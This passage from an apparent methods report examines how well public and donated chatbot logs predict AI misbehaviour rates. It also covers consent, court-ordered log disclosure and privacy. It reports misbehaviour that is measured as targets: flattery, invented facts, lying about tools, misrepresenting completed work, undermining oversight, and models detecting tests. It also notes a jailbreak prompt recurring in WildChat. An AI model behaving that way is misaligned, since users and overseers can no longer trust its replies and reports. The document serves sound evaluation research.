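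Paying participants can raise compliance. According to m-Path, which makes experience sampling software, *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021) found that compliance was 7% higher in studies that paid them, and whether researchers pay seems to matter more than how much. Howard and Lamb found that unannounced bonuses made no difference, and that students answered fewer surveys in the week after winning a gift card.

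Recruiting more participants doesn't necessarily reduce bias. If higher pay doubled uptake from 2.1% to 4.2% but attracted the same kind of people, the bias in the earlier example would shrink only from 1.96 points to 1.92. Halving the gap between participants and everyone else would halve the bias. Researchers would therefore do better to find and address the reasons people with sensitive chats refuse than to offer everyone another $20.

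When none of these methods is convincing, researchers can calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose that 10 of the 38 students (26%) in the two-week study had received a seriously bad reply. The share among all 50 who enrolled would be 20% if none of the 12 missing students had received one, and 44% if all of them had. That range is wide but informative, and it requires no assumptions about the missing students.

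When misbehaviour is rare, allowing for the worst case in the missing conversations gives a range too wide to be useful. If a replay covered 80% of a large log and found harassment in 0.06% of replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to just over 20%. Testers can instead calculate how high the rate in the missing conversations would have to be to change the conclusion. With 20% missing, it would have to be 3.5 times the measured rate to make the overall rate 1.5 times as high, a difference equal to the typical error of OpenAI's forecasts. A missing-conversation rate that high seems plausible for invented facts in conversations about long documents, but less so for behaviour that has little to do with files or privacy.

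The most direct remedy is to go back to some of the people who refused. Cho and colleagues call direct follow-up ideal but often too expensive. Instead of asking for the chats again, researchers could pay a small random sample of refusers to answer one anonymous question, such as how often they discuss health or relationships with a chatbot. Some would refuse that as well, but the answers would give at least a rough estimate of q, the number in the formula that can't be calculated from the log.

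## How well existing chat collections represent real use

Few researchers can sample a chatbot company's logs or follow hundreds of volunteers for weeks, so most use chat collections published by others. How people came to be in a collection affects what it can show, and a collection that answers one question well may be useless for another.

### Representative of what?

A chat collection can be representative only of a particular population, such as all of this month's ChatGPT conversations, and only for a particular quantity, such as how often a model flatters its users.

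The earlier formula for the rate of misbehaviour, r = Σ p(s) × m(s), shows when a lopsided collection does harm. If situation s makes up a share p′(s) of the collection instead of its true share p(s), the estimated rate is off by

Σ [p′(s) − p(s)] × m(s)

Suppose 60% of the chats in a collection ask for help with writing and 40% ask for advice, while the shares in real use are 30% and 70%. A model that flatters users in 2% of writing chats and 6% of advice chats will have a flattery rate of 3.6% in the collection and 4.8% in real use. But if the model invents facts in 3% of each kind of chat, the collection will give the right rate for invented facts. The collection would also correctly show that this model flatters more than one that does so half as often in each kind of chat. These comparisons assume that the writing requests in the collection are like other people's writing requests, which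 is often doubtful.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction*, measured how often users in three public collections tested, revised or extended ideas instead of just taking the answer. In coding conversations, users did this in 9.2% of their messages in WildChat, 5.4% in LMSYS-Chat-1M and 15.2% in ShareChat. In writing conversations, the figures were 2.2%, 1.5% and 5.2%. For both tasks, the highest rate is about three times the lowest, but the behaviour is more common in coding than in writing in all three collections.

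### Free access in return for the chats

WildChat collected chats from two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a site where people exchange machine-learning models. The chatbots ran on OpenAI's models and needed no account, but users had to agree to share their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) calls WildChat probably the best public dataset, but suggests that its users are more technical than average.

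*Adopt ≠ Adapt* compared WildChat with the chats of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot. For creative writing the figures were 21.6% and 3.5%, and for travel 0.6% and 3.2%. Overall, WildChat conversations looked more like those of Copilot's heaviest users than those of its light users. Some of the gap must come from the products, since Copilot was part of a search engine and people used it mostly to look things up.

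A few people can also dominate a topic. *WildChat* reports that one prompt for getting around the model's safety rules appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users.

The later release contains large bursts of prompts built from identical templates, for tasks such as translation, which probably came from programs rather than people chatting. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* left out everything from September 2024 onwards for this reason. A random sample of the whole release would include some of this traffic.

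### People testing models and people publishing links

LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a free website where visitors could talk to one model or compare two side by side. The site published rankings of the models to keep visitors interested (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023), so many people came to try models out. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as shorter than WildChat's, with more odd cases and badly defined tasks. Models refused about 2.5% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M requests sampled for that paper, compared with under 1% in WildChat. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found that adversarial and explicit prompts tended to come early in the conversations.

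Zheng and colleagues also found many near-identical prompts that a script may have submitted, and they warn that the topics may not match real use. The collection could still be useful for studying how people probe a new model. It is a poor choice for a test that models should not recognise as a test, because trick questions were one reason GPT-5.2 mistook real conversations for tests.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used the Internet Archive to collect conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. The users did not know while typing that researchers would read their chats. But they usually decided to share after seeing the reply, so the collection probably favours conversations in which the original model did something impressive, funny or alarming. Replacing the original reply with a new model's doesn't undo that selection.

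How a collection gathers its conversations also affects how much offensive material it contains. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, 3.08% in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 2.9% in ShareChat. Most of WildChat's flagged messages were sexual. People may type such messages more freely without an account, and they are unlikely to share them through a public link. The true rate for ordinary chatbot use could be higher or lower than any of these. The version of WildChat that excludes flagged conversations would be a bad source for a test of harassment.

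It is hard to say how much of any such difference comes from how people entered the collection. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which used both ShareChat and WildChat, notes that differences between the two also reflect where the users lived and which models replied.

### Donated histories

In data donation, people ask a company for their own records and give them to researchers. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, paid 300 people in the United States and four European countries for their ChatGPT histories and named the collection InVivoGPT. Donors' activity spanned 714 days on average. They had most of their chats before they heard of the study, so reactivity is much less of a concern than in WildChat.

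InVivoGPT accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Of WildChat's 2.6 million supposed users, 837 met the same conditions. A random sample of 300 of them averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 for InVivoGPT's donors. So even WildChat's most persistent users don't look like established ChatGPT users, perhaps because they had their longer conversations elsewhere. But because of its entry conditions, InVivoGPT provides little evidence about newcomers and occasional users.

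*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used complete histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with about 162 conversations each. Other donation studies mostly miss these countries, but all the donors in this one were paid workers on a crowdsourcing site.

Evidence on who donates is mixed. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared donors with non-donors among established ChatGPT users and found almost no difference in usage and only small demographic differences. But donors differed more from the wider group of survey participants. For example, 40% of donors lived in the UK, compared with 71% of participants. Most of the selection apparently happened before the final decision to donate.

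People's final decision about whether to donate their chats can matter more when the chats are intimate. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, for their logs. The 237 donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves than users who didn't donate. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate. The donated logs probably overstate how much a typical user confides in a character.

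### Company samples

A company can sample its own traffic at random, without recruiting anyone. The sample still has gaps (OpenAI's replay, for example, lacked temporary chats and attached files), but it is much closer to current use than any public collection. Its main drawback is that outsiders can't examine it.

| | Dates | Conversations | Average turns | Link to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
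| WildChat, first release | Apr 2023 to May 2024 | 1.04 million | 2.5 | hashed IP address |
| WildChat, later release | Apr 2023 to Jul 2025 | 4.7 million | 1.7 | hashed IP address |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Apr to Aug 2023 | 1 million | 2.0 | none |
| ShareChat | Apr 2023 to Oct 2025 | 142,808 | 4.6 | none for most |
| InVivoGPT | Dec 2022 to Jan 2026 | 138,231 | 6.0 | full history |
| Four-country donation | Dec 2022 to Feb 2026 | 202,590 | not given | full history |
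| OpenAI's replay sample | Aug 2025 to Mar 2026 | 1.3 million | not given | removed |

### Collections of agents at work

The large public chat collections contain little work by agents, but programmers' logs are starting to fill this gap. *SWE-chat* (2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions between programmers and coding agents, from more than 700 public projects. These programmers had chosen to install a logging tool, so they are early adopters. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined part of this collection with histories that other programmers had left in public projects, for a total of 20,574 sessions from September 2024 to April 2026.

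*AgentLogs* (2026) is much larger, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It criticises SWE-chat for favouring successful work, because a session was included only if its developer saved the log to their project. AgentLogs avoids that problem, but nearly all its sessions come from a single product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and the popular public projects it covers may differ a good deal from a company's private code.

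*Search Arena* (2025) contains about 24,000 conversations with models that could search the web. Its prompts are on average about a tenth as long as WildChat's, partly because people ask a search tool different things. Giving WildChat prompts to a model with a search tool would therefore test an unusual use of that tool.

### Topics compared with OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI publishes and regularly updates figures on how people use individual ChatGPT accounts, based on messages from July 2024 to September 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's global figures with 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia.

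| | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| User wants the chatbot to do a task | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| User wants information or advice | 13.9% | 42.1% |
| Topic: writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Topic: practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Topic: self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that Australians may use ChatGPT more for work and for getting tasks done, though they warn that the comparison is not controlled. Much of the gap more likely comes from WildChat itself. When they applied the same labels to WildChat conversations from other countries, the work-related shares were also above the worldwide ChatGPT figure, at 40.9% in the United Kingdom, 51.0% in the United States, 53.0% in Canada and 83.8% in China.

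WildChat has too few chats about practical guidance. This matters for a test of flattery, because those are the chats where people ask whether their plan is good. Counting each one about twice would correct their share, but it wouldn't add the kinds of advice that WildChat's users never sought.

Topics also change over time. Writing made up 53.7% of the Australian conversations in November 2023. Self-expression, which includes small talk and role play, was generally below 10% until late 2024 but reached 60.1% in June 2025. An average over the whole period therefore describes neither 2023 nor 2025 well. ChatGPT's own traffic has changed less. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of OpenAI's 2025 usage study, writing fell from 36% to 24% of use while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%.

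### OpenAI's test of WildChat

These differences would matter less if old public chats still gave roughly the right rates of misbehaviour. In June 2026 OpenAI published a test of this, in which Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT.

The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. If the real rate were 50 per 100,000, an average error would put the WildChat estimate at about 20 or 122. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but too rough to detect a 50% rise.

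Comparing models is no easier. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, its predictions were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but someone choosing between two models this way would still be wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

A companion post by Sheahan and Carroll added two older models, o3 and GPT-5, and covered 19 categories. 95% of its WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, once by WildChat rate and once by real rate. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order every time.

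Outside testers usually can't read a model's full reasoning, so both publications also report how much worse the estimates are when the grader sees only the model's actions and replies. The table gives the average error for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools.

| | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader does not |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, three models | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Sheahan and Carroll, five models | 3.6 | 4.0 |

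The average loss is small and was not statistically significant in the three-model analysis. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, probably because a confident reply doesn't show that the model was uncertain.

The largest errors came in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report that errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. The 37 can't be the same kind of average as the 3.6 in the table. No error can be below 1, so if all eight categories of misaligned behaviour average 3.6, the six can average at most about 5.5. The 37 probably comes from a plain average dominated by a few very large errors, so it is better read as a sign that some estimates were wildly wrong than as the typical error.

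Even this may understate the problem for agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where agent work is much less common than in OpenAI's coding product. Testers who want to predict a coding agent's behavior should start from coding sessions.

### Why chats from 2023 still predict

This is partly because a new model's own habits can appear in an old conversation, as calculator hacking did. Many ordinary requests have also changed little. A request for a cover letter gave a model much the same opportunity to invent a qualification in 2023 as it does now.

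Another possible reason, based on the formula at the start of this section, is that a collection with the wrong mix of topics can still give a good estimate if the model misbehaves about equally often in each topic, or if errors in different topics cancel out. Some kinds of misbehaviour are also thousands of times more common than others, so WildChat can rank them roughly correctly even when its estimates of individual rates are a few times too high or low.

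Replays of recent private data also differ from the live product, and this mismatch caused most of the largest GPT-5.4 errors. Because both kinds of replay share it, the gap between them is narrower.

OpenAI's test doesn't show how much each of these reasons contributes, or that WildChat will keep working. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little during 2024, and most of the change in overall use came from new users who behaved differently. If the same is true of ChatGPT, a collection from 2023 will resemble current use less and less as new kinds of people join, even if the people in it haven't changed their habits.

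WildChat might not beat the simpler forecast that a new model's rates will match the previous model's. For the GPT-5.4 rates that Williams and colleagues list, assuming no change since GPT-5.2 gives a typical error of about 1.8, compared with WildChat's average of 2.44, though that average covers three models. However, an outside tester usually doesn't know the previous model's real rates, so WildChat may be the best option available.

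### Models from other companies

Outsiders would most like to use WildChat to compare models from different companies, but OpenAI could check WildChat-based estimates only for its own models. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat predicts the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models, since it consists of old ChatGPT conversations.

WildChat might be less representative for testing models from companies other than OpenAI. All the earlier replies in it came from OpenAI's models, so a Claude or Gemini model has to continue a conversation in another model's style. People also use the products differently. In ShareChat, 63.3% of requests to the search service Perplexity sought information, compared with 34.2% of requests to ChatGPT, and Claude had the highest share of requests for technical help. Even if WildChat matched ChatGPT's traffic perfectly,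 it would have the wrong mix of requests for Perplexity.

A fair comparison on WildChat therefore shows how two models respond to the same requests, but not which model misbehaves more often with its own users. To find that out, each company would have to replay WildChat with its own models and compare the results with its own traffic, as OpenAI did.

### The close match with Petri

Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4, which was given no list of categories, judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. The study had no real-world rates of misalignment to check the results against.

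The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, an automated audit developed by Anthropic. Petri uses a model to invent long scenarios that might provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.97, and the rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. The agreement is surprising because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

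Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri results, but don't know which is right. Tests on WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. If so, tests on ordinary chats could provide some evidence about dangers that never appear in those chats. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily with requests. The two methods would then agree because both measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour.

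Much of the agreement could also come from models improving over time. Newer models tended to score better on both measures, and any two measures that improve with each generation will rank old and new models similarly. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a harder test. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

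The order of the 15 models hardly changed when Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading with o3, which makes the choice of judge less of a worry. But o3, like the original judge, is an OpenAI model and might favour other OpenAI models, so a judge from another company would have been more convincing.

Researchers could test the two explanations by splitting Petri's score into common faults and serious ones, such as sabotage or deliberate deception, and checking how well WildChat results predict each part. If they predicted only the common faults, the second explanation would be much more likely. If they also predicted the serious ones among models of similar age and general quality, ordinary chats would reveal more about dangerous behaviour than their content suggests.

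## Consent from users and from the people they mention

Users give researchers permission to use their chats in various ways, such as signing a form, clicking on a pop-up or leaving a default setting on. These permissions differ in what users knew when they gave them and in what they could later undo. They also cover only the user, so a person who agrees to share a chat about their marriage hasn't consented on their spouse's behalf.

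### What counts as consent

European data protection law defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of what a person wants, and lets people withdraw it at any time. Consent to a chat study is informed if people know what researchers will collect, who will read it and what could go wrong. It is specific if they agree to a particular use rather than to anything the researchers think of later. It is revocable if people can withdraw it and the researchers will then delete the data, or at least stop using it.

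By this standard, accepting a chatbot's terms of service is weak consent at best. The terms cover many uses at once, and someone who objects to one can only go without the product. Leaving a default setting on is even weaker consent, because the user may never have opened the settings menu. A user who makes a link public wanted somebody to see the conversation, but may not have wanted researchers to store and analyse it.

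A company may still be acting lawfully in all three cases, because European law allows it to process personal data on grounds other than consent, including its own "legitimate interests".

Participants may not understand a study even after reading a long consent form. In *Longform recordings of everyday life*, Cychosz, Romeo and colleagues (2020) recommend that studies recording many hours of sound have participants listen to sample clips and take a short quiz on what they are agreeing to. A chat study could show people an invented chat history and everything a model guessed about its author.

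The same guidance recommends giving participants few details about data storage and sharing, because researchers will probably need to change these arrangements later. Researchers can reasonably leave out the name of a server, but participants would surely want to know about any plan to publish the chats.

### Briefing, payment and the right to delete

EAR researchers routinely let participants review and delete clips before anyone else listens. In *Conversational Time Travel*, a study of 51 spouses, researchers explained this rule before participants put the recorder on. In the California study by Manson and Robbins, students returned the device, then listened on headphones, using their hourly diaries to find the moments that worried them. Across EAR studies, people delete well under 1% of their clips.

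Other studies give participants more frequent chances to delete data. *Benchmarking Mental Health Status Using Passive Sensor Data* (Kilshaw, Boggins and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in Utah in which adults wear an audio recorder for a week. Staff phone each participant every evening and ask whether to delete any part of that day's recording. Participants can also skip any questionnaire item.

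The Utah study pays in stages: $25 for the first questionnaires, $14.28 for each full day of recording and phone data, and $20 for each of two later questionnaires. Someone who stops after four days of recording still earns about $82. In the two-week sycophancy study, Jain and colleagues paid $75, but only to students who completed everything on time. Students could withdraw by email and have their data deleted, but they would then receive nothing. That rule probably reduces drop-out, but it also gives a student who has second thoughts on day 13 a financial reason to stay.

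The EAR rule would be easy to apply to a short chat study, since participants could read their conversations before any researcher opened them, but it is harder to apply to years of history. The people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Karnam and colleagues had about 2,750 turns each on average, far more than most would reread for a small payment. But ChatGPT gives each conversation a title, and a searchable list of titles could serve the same purpose as the EAR diary.

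### People who never agreed

The EAR also records people who have not signed anything. California is one of 11 to 13 US states (lawyers disagree on the number) that require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. Manson and Robbins argue, on their lawyers' advice, that someone who sees the warning button can no longer expect the conversation to be private, so continuing to talk is passive consent.

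Utah requires only one party's consent to record a conversation, but Kilshaw and colleagues still give participants a badge to wear and let them pause the recorder if anyone asks. Cychosz and colleagues advise participants to ask permission at home, tell friends about the recorder and carry a card that explains the study. Researchers can easily forget about bystanders. *Applying a Digital Health Checklist and Readability Tools to Improve Informed Consent* reviewed a consent form for a study with a wearable microphone and found that the form did not mention them.

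Buttons, badges and cards work only if the other person is present. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her husband has started drinking again and that she has secretly found a flat. He can't see a button or ask her to pause, and the chat contains only her side. Researchers can't ask for his consent either, because doing so would reveal what she had written.

More useful precedents come from studies that couldn't ask bystanders for consent. For *Eye Tracking in the Wild*, older adults in Switzerland wore a camera that filmed other shoppers in a supermarket. The researchers promised never to publish footage of bystanders. Coders skipped any video that showed someone they knew, and participants who wanted a copy of their video got one with the other shoppers cut out. A chat study could adopt all three rules. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, which examines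 software that transcribes medical appointments, urges developers to consider how their software handles the relatives and friends patients mention. Ideally, the software would flag them.

What a user's consent covers depends on who the other person is. The woman's marriage is also part of her own life, so it seems reasonable to let her share her account with a small research team that will keep it confidential. Sharing a colleague's pasted email is more doubtful because it contains the colleague's own words. A doctor who pastes in a patient's notes owes the patient confidentiality and can't waive it on the patient's behalf, so researchers should ask clinicians to leave such chats out.

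Excluding every chat that describes another person would go too far, because it would remove nearly all the chats in which people ask a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel. A test of flattery needs those chats most.

### Four routes to chat data

| | What people knew while typing | What they could undo |
|---|---|---|
| Company default setting | at most, that the company might use their chats to improve its models | future use, by switching the setting off |
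| WildChat | that their chats might become public | very little after release |
| Two-week panel | that a research team would collect their queries | single queries, or all of them by withdrawing |
| Data donation | usually nothing, because the study came later | the donation, by not uploading it or by later withdrawing consent |

In late 2025, ChatGPT's default settings let OpenAI train on chats from personal accounts but not business accounts. Until that autumn, Anthropic did not train on ordinary users' chats by default. It then asked those users to choose, with the switch already set to allow training. It would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed training and for 30 days otherwise. Google's default settings for Gemini also allowed training on adults' chats. If human reviewers had seen a chat, Google could keep it for up to three years, even if the user deleted it. Companies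 often revise such terms, so a long history may include chats made under different terms.

*WildChat* asked more openly. Visitors first saw an agreement under which the service could collect their messages and technical details, use them for research and product development, publish them, and keep them for as long as necessary. A second pop-up asked only about publication and sharing. People who declined could not use the chatbot, so users were in effect trading their chats for free access. Visitors had no accounts, which protected their anonymity but would make it hard for someone who later regretted a chat to prove that it was theirs.

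Students in the two-week study signed a fuller consent form, which promised that the team would publish only aggregate results and delete any query a student redacted. Redacting a query removed it from the study, but it had already been sent to OpenAI, which processed the queries under its own data policies.

Data donation relies on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Karnam and colleagues explained the risks to donors, then had them upload this copy to a website. They paid each donor $5 for their conversations, or about one cent per conversation, and small extra sums for optional material such as uploaded files. They did not collect the file containing the donor's name, email address and phone number.

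About half of their donors lived in the United States, where people generally can't rely on European access rights. This made little difference, because OpenAI offers users an export function wherever they live. The donors of the large collection from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan used the same function.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek and analysed conversations from 613 people. Donors gave explicit consent before uploading anything. The researchers keep the chats on secure servers, will not release them, and have promised to delete them within three years of completing the study. Other researchers can see only mock data that illustrate the format.

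Even in this careful study, the researchers sent 1,000 donated prompts to the four companies' models to compare how often different models search the web. They used only opening messages, excluded conversations that an automated check had flagged as containing personal information, and read every remaining prompt themselves. Any replay of donated chats on a commercial model similarly sends text to a company, so the consent form should list the companies that will receive it.

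Asking users to donate their chats comes closest to capturing ordinary behaviour while giving users a real choice, because most of the chats predate the study and donors know what they are sharing before they decide.

### Uses that people could not foresee

People usually remember roughly what they typed, but they can't usually tell what a model could infer from it. A donor might remember asking about recipes and sleeping tablets without realising that the two together suggest a diagnosis. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used the histories from the four-country collection to study what ChatGPT logs and memory can reveal about people's health. Jain and colleagues cite research in which language models inferred personality traits from conversations of only 15 turns.

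Consent to share text therefore becomes less informed as models get better at drawing inferences. Consent forms could specify which inferences researchers may draw, as well as which data they may use. For example, a form could allow researchers to count flattering replies but forbid them to predict illnesses. Researchers who later wanted to predict illnesses would have to ask again, so they would need to keep participants' contact details, which creates another privacy risk.

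Another remedy is to set a date for deleting the data. Cychosz and colleagues advise against promising to destroy data, because other researchers may need it to check the results or answer new questions. That argument is strong for recordings of a language with few remaining speakers, but weaker for a chat history, which reveals more as inference methods improve and represents current use less well as it ages. Three years seems a reasonable compromise for alignment tests, though both donation studies start counting only when the project ends.

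Withdrawal is much less effective after a public release. The WildChat team could remove a conversation from its own copy, but not from the copies others had downloaded. The team had also trained a model, WildLlama, on conversations collected up to 16 July 2023, so deleting a June conversation from the collection that August would not have removed its influence on the model. An honest consent form would say that withdrawal works until publication and has little effect afterwards. A waiting period of, say, a month between collection and release would help.

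A company might also want to publish conversations that users shared only to improve its product. Suppose it builds an alignment test from the chats of users who left the training setting on. Running the test on its next model plausibly counts as improving the product, and publishing the overall rate of misbehaviour reveals nothing about any individual. Publishing the prompts would let outsiders check the result, but users who accepted that the company might read their chats did not agree to make them public.

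The company should ask users for consent again before sharing their conversations outside the company. Cychosz and colleagues recommend offering separate choices for sharing with selected research teams, all verified researchers, and the general public. A user who refused public release could still let selected outside evaluators check the test under a confidentiality agreement.

### Shared links that turned up in search results

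ChatGPT users can create a link that opens a conversation for anyone with the link. In 2025 OpenAI also let users tick a box to make the shared conversation discoverable by search engines. That July, journalists found thousands of these conversations through Google, including some about mental health and relationships. OpenAI quickly removed the option and began working to get the pages out of search results.

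Users had taken two deliberate steps, creating the link and ticking the box, though many seem to have misunderstood what they were agreeing to, perhaps because they only wanted to send the conversation to a friend. A researcher could truthfully describe the collected pages as public, but some users' consent was not informed, and they could not revoke it once someone had copied the page.

Shared links can also be part of a study with proper consent, as in the MonitrLLM pilot by Ojewale and colleagues. Students could view or delete their submissions at any time. They could also keep a chat out of the analysis by disabling its link before the researchers retrieved the transcript. But to take part, students had to create a page that anyone with the address could read. Uploading a file directly to the researchers would avoid this.

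### Court orders in the *New York Times* case

A court can override what a company has promised its users. *The New York Times* and other plaintiffs are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT logs as evidence. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

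On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified logs. OpenAI filed an objection later that month. Wang refused to reconsider the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025), she found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk given the protections in place.

District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026 (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*). OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work. Stein affirmed Wang's rejection of that proposal and found that she had adequately weighed users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the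 three safeguards she had relied on: a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, de-identification, and a protective order limiting how the parties could use them.

OpenAI therefore lost the dispute over the 20 million logs. In March 2026, Wang ordered it to produce 88 million more output logs, dating from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing books and news articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

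No setting would have let users veto the disclosure. Turning off training changes how OpenAI uses a chat, but a court can demand any relevant record that the company still holds. Academic researchers face a similar problem, and Cychosz and colleagues warn that a court might demand recordings that have little to do with the case. Consent forms should therefore promise confidentiality only as far as the law allows. Deleting the data before anyone asks for them is the surest protection, which is another reason to set a deletion date.

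### Fuller consent or a fuller sample

Asking clearly for consent gives more people the chance to refuse, and those who refuse may differ from those who agree. Cychosz and colleagues describe a 2018 survey of 210 American parents about recording their children's daily lives. Only 41% were at least somewhat willing to share audio, and 15% were extremely willing to collect it. Telling parents about privacy-protecting techniques made little difference, but parents said they would be more willing if they received feedback, such as advice on parenting. The parents were answering about a hypothetical study, so they might respond differently to a real invitation.

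Manson and Robbins compared the personalities of their EAR volunteers with those of students from the same university who had only filled in a questionnaire. The volunteers were moderately more conscientious and scored lower on emotionality, a trait that includes anxiety and emotional dependence on others. If chat studies attract similar volunteers, they will miss some of the users most likely to rely on a chatbot for support. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consent, because the volunteers all had to wear the button and were paid $50 for three days' work, while the other students were fulfilling a course requirement.

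Researchers' plans to share data can lead them to exclude some people before asking anyone for consent. Kilshaw and colleagues exclude people with a confirmed history of child abuse or recent violence towards a partner, partly because professionals are legally required to report such events, which would make the data unshareable for most purposes. Cychosz and colleagues expect that telling participants about this requirement will lead some to withdraw or hide abuse, but consider that a necessary drawback of being honest with them.

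Asking for consent can similarly raise or lower the share of intimate chats among those donated. As described earlier, people who donated their Character.AI logs confided more in the chatbot than those who refused, while people who donated ordinary ChatGPT histories used ChatGPT much like other established users.

An invented example shows how the consent method can affect how much a sample underrepresents private troubles. Suppose 3.6% of all chats on a service concern private troubles, and everyone has the same number of chats. If users are included by default, 90% stay in the sample, and private troubles make up 3% of their chats and 9% of the chats of those who opt out. If users are clearly asked for consent, 30% agree, and private troubles make up 2.2% of their chats and 4.2% of everyone else's.

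| | Share in the sample | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting | 3.0% | 0.6 points too low |
| Clear request | 2.2% | 1.4 points too low |

Including people by default gives the better estimate because so few opt out, even though those who do are more unusual. It does so by including many people who never decided whether to take part.

The best compromise is to require more explicit permission for more intrusive uses. A company can reasonably count misbehaviour automatically in chats covered by its default setting if it explains this plainly and makes opting out easy. If people will read the chats, follow one user for weeks or publish anything that user wrote, researchers should ask for explicit consent and accept a smaller sample. The company could then run the same grader on both sets of chats. If the grader flagged flattery in 3% of replies in the default sample and 2% in the consented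 one, outside researchers would have a rough idea of how far their own samples might be off.

A company could measure the effect of consent more directly by randomly showing users different requests. For example, one request could mention only research, and another could also list who will read the chats and what a model might infer. The company could then compare how many people agreed to each request, as well as the topics and misbehaviour rates in their earlier chats, using totals that no researcher could trace to a person. People who received the shorter request should see the full information before anyone reads their chats.

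## Protecting privacy without spoiling the test

People who share their chats for research usually expect to stay anonymous. Researchers try to ensure this through de-identification, which means removing names and other details that point to a person. Re-identification means working out from the remaining text whose record it is, and it is generally easier with a long conversation history than with a single chat. Stronger protections tend to remove or change something that an alignment test needs.

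### How harmless details combine

Suppose a city has a million adults, and a chatbot user there mentions that she is a nurse. If one adult in 200 is a nurse, she could be any of 5,000 people. A week later she asks how to feed bees in winter. If one adult in 100 keeps bees, about 50 candidates remain. Then she asks about schools for her twins. If one adult in 50 has twins, only one candidate is left. (This assumes the three traits are unrelated.) None of these chats would identify her by itself, but a history that links all three could.

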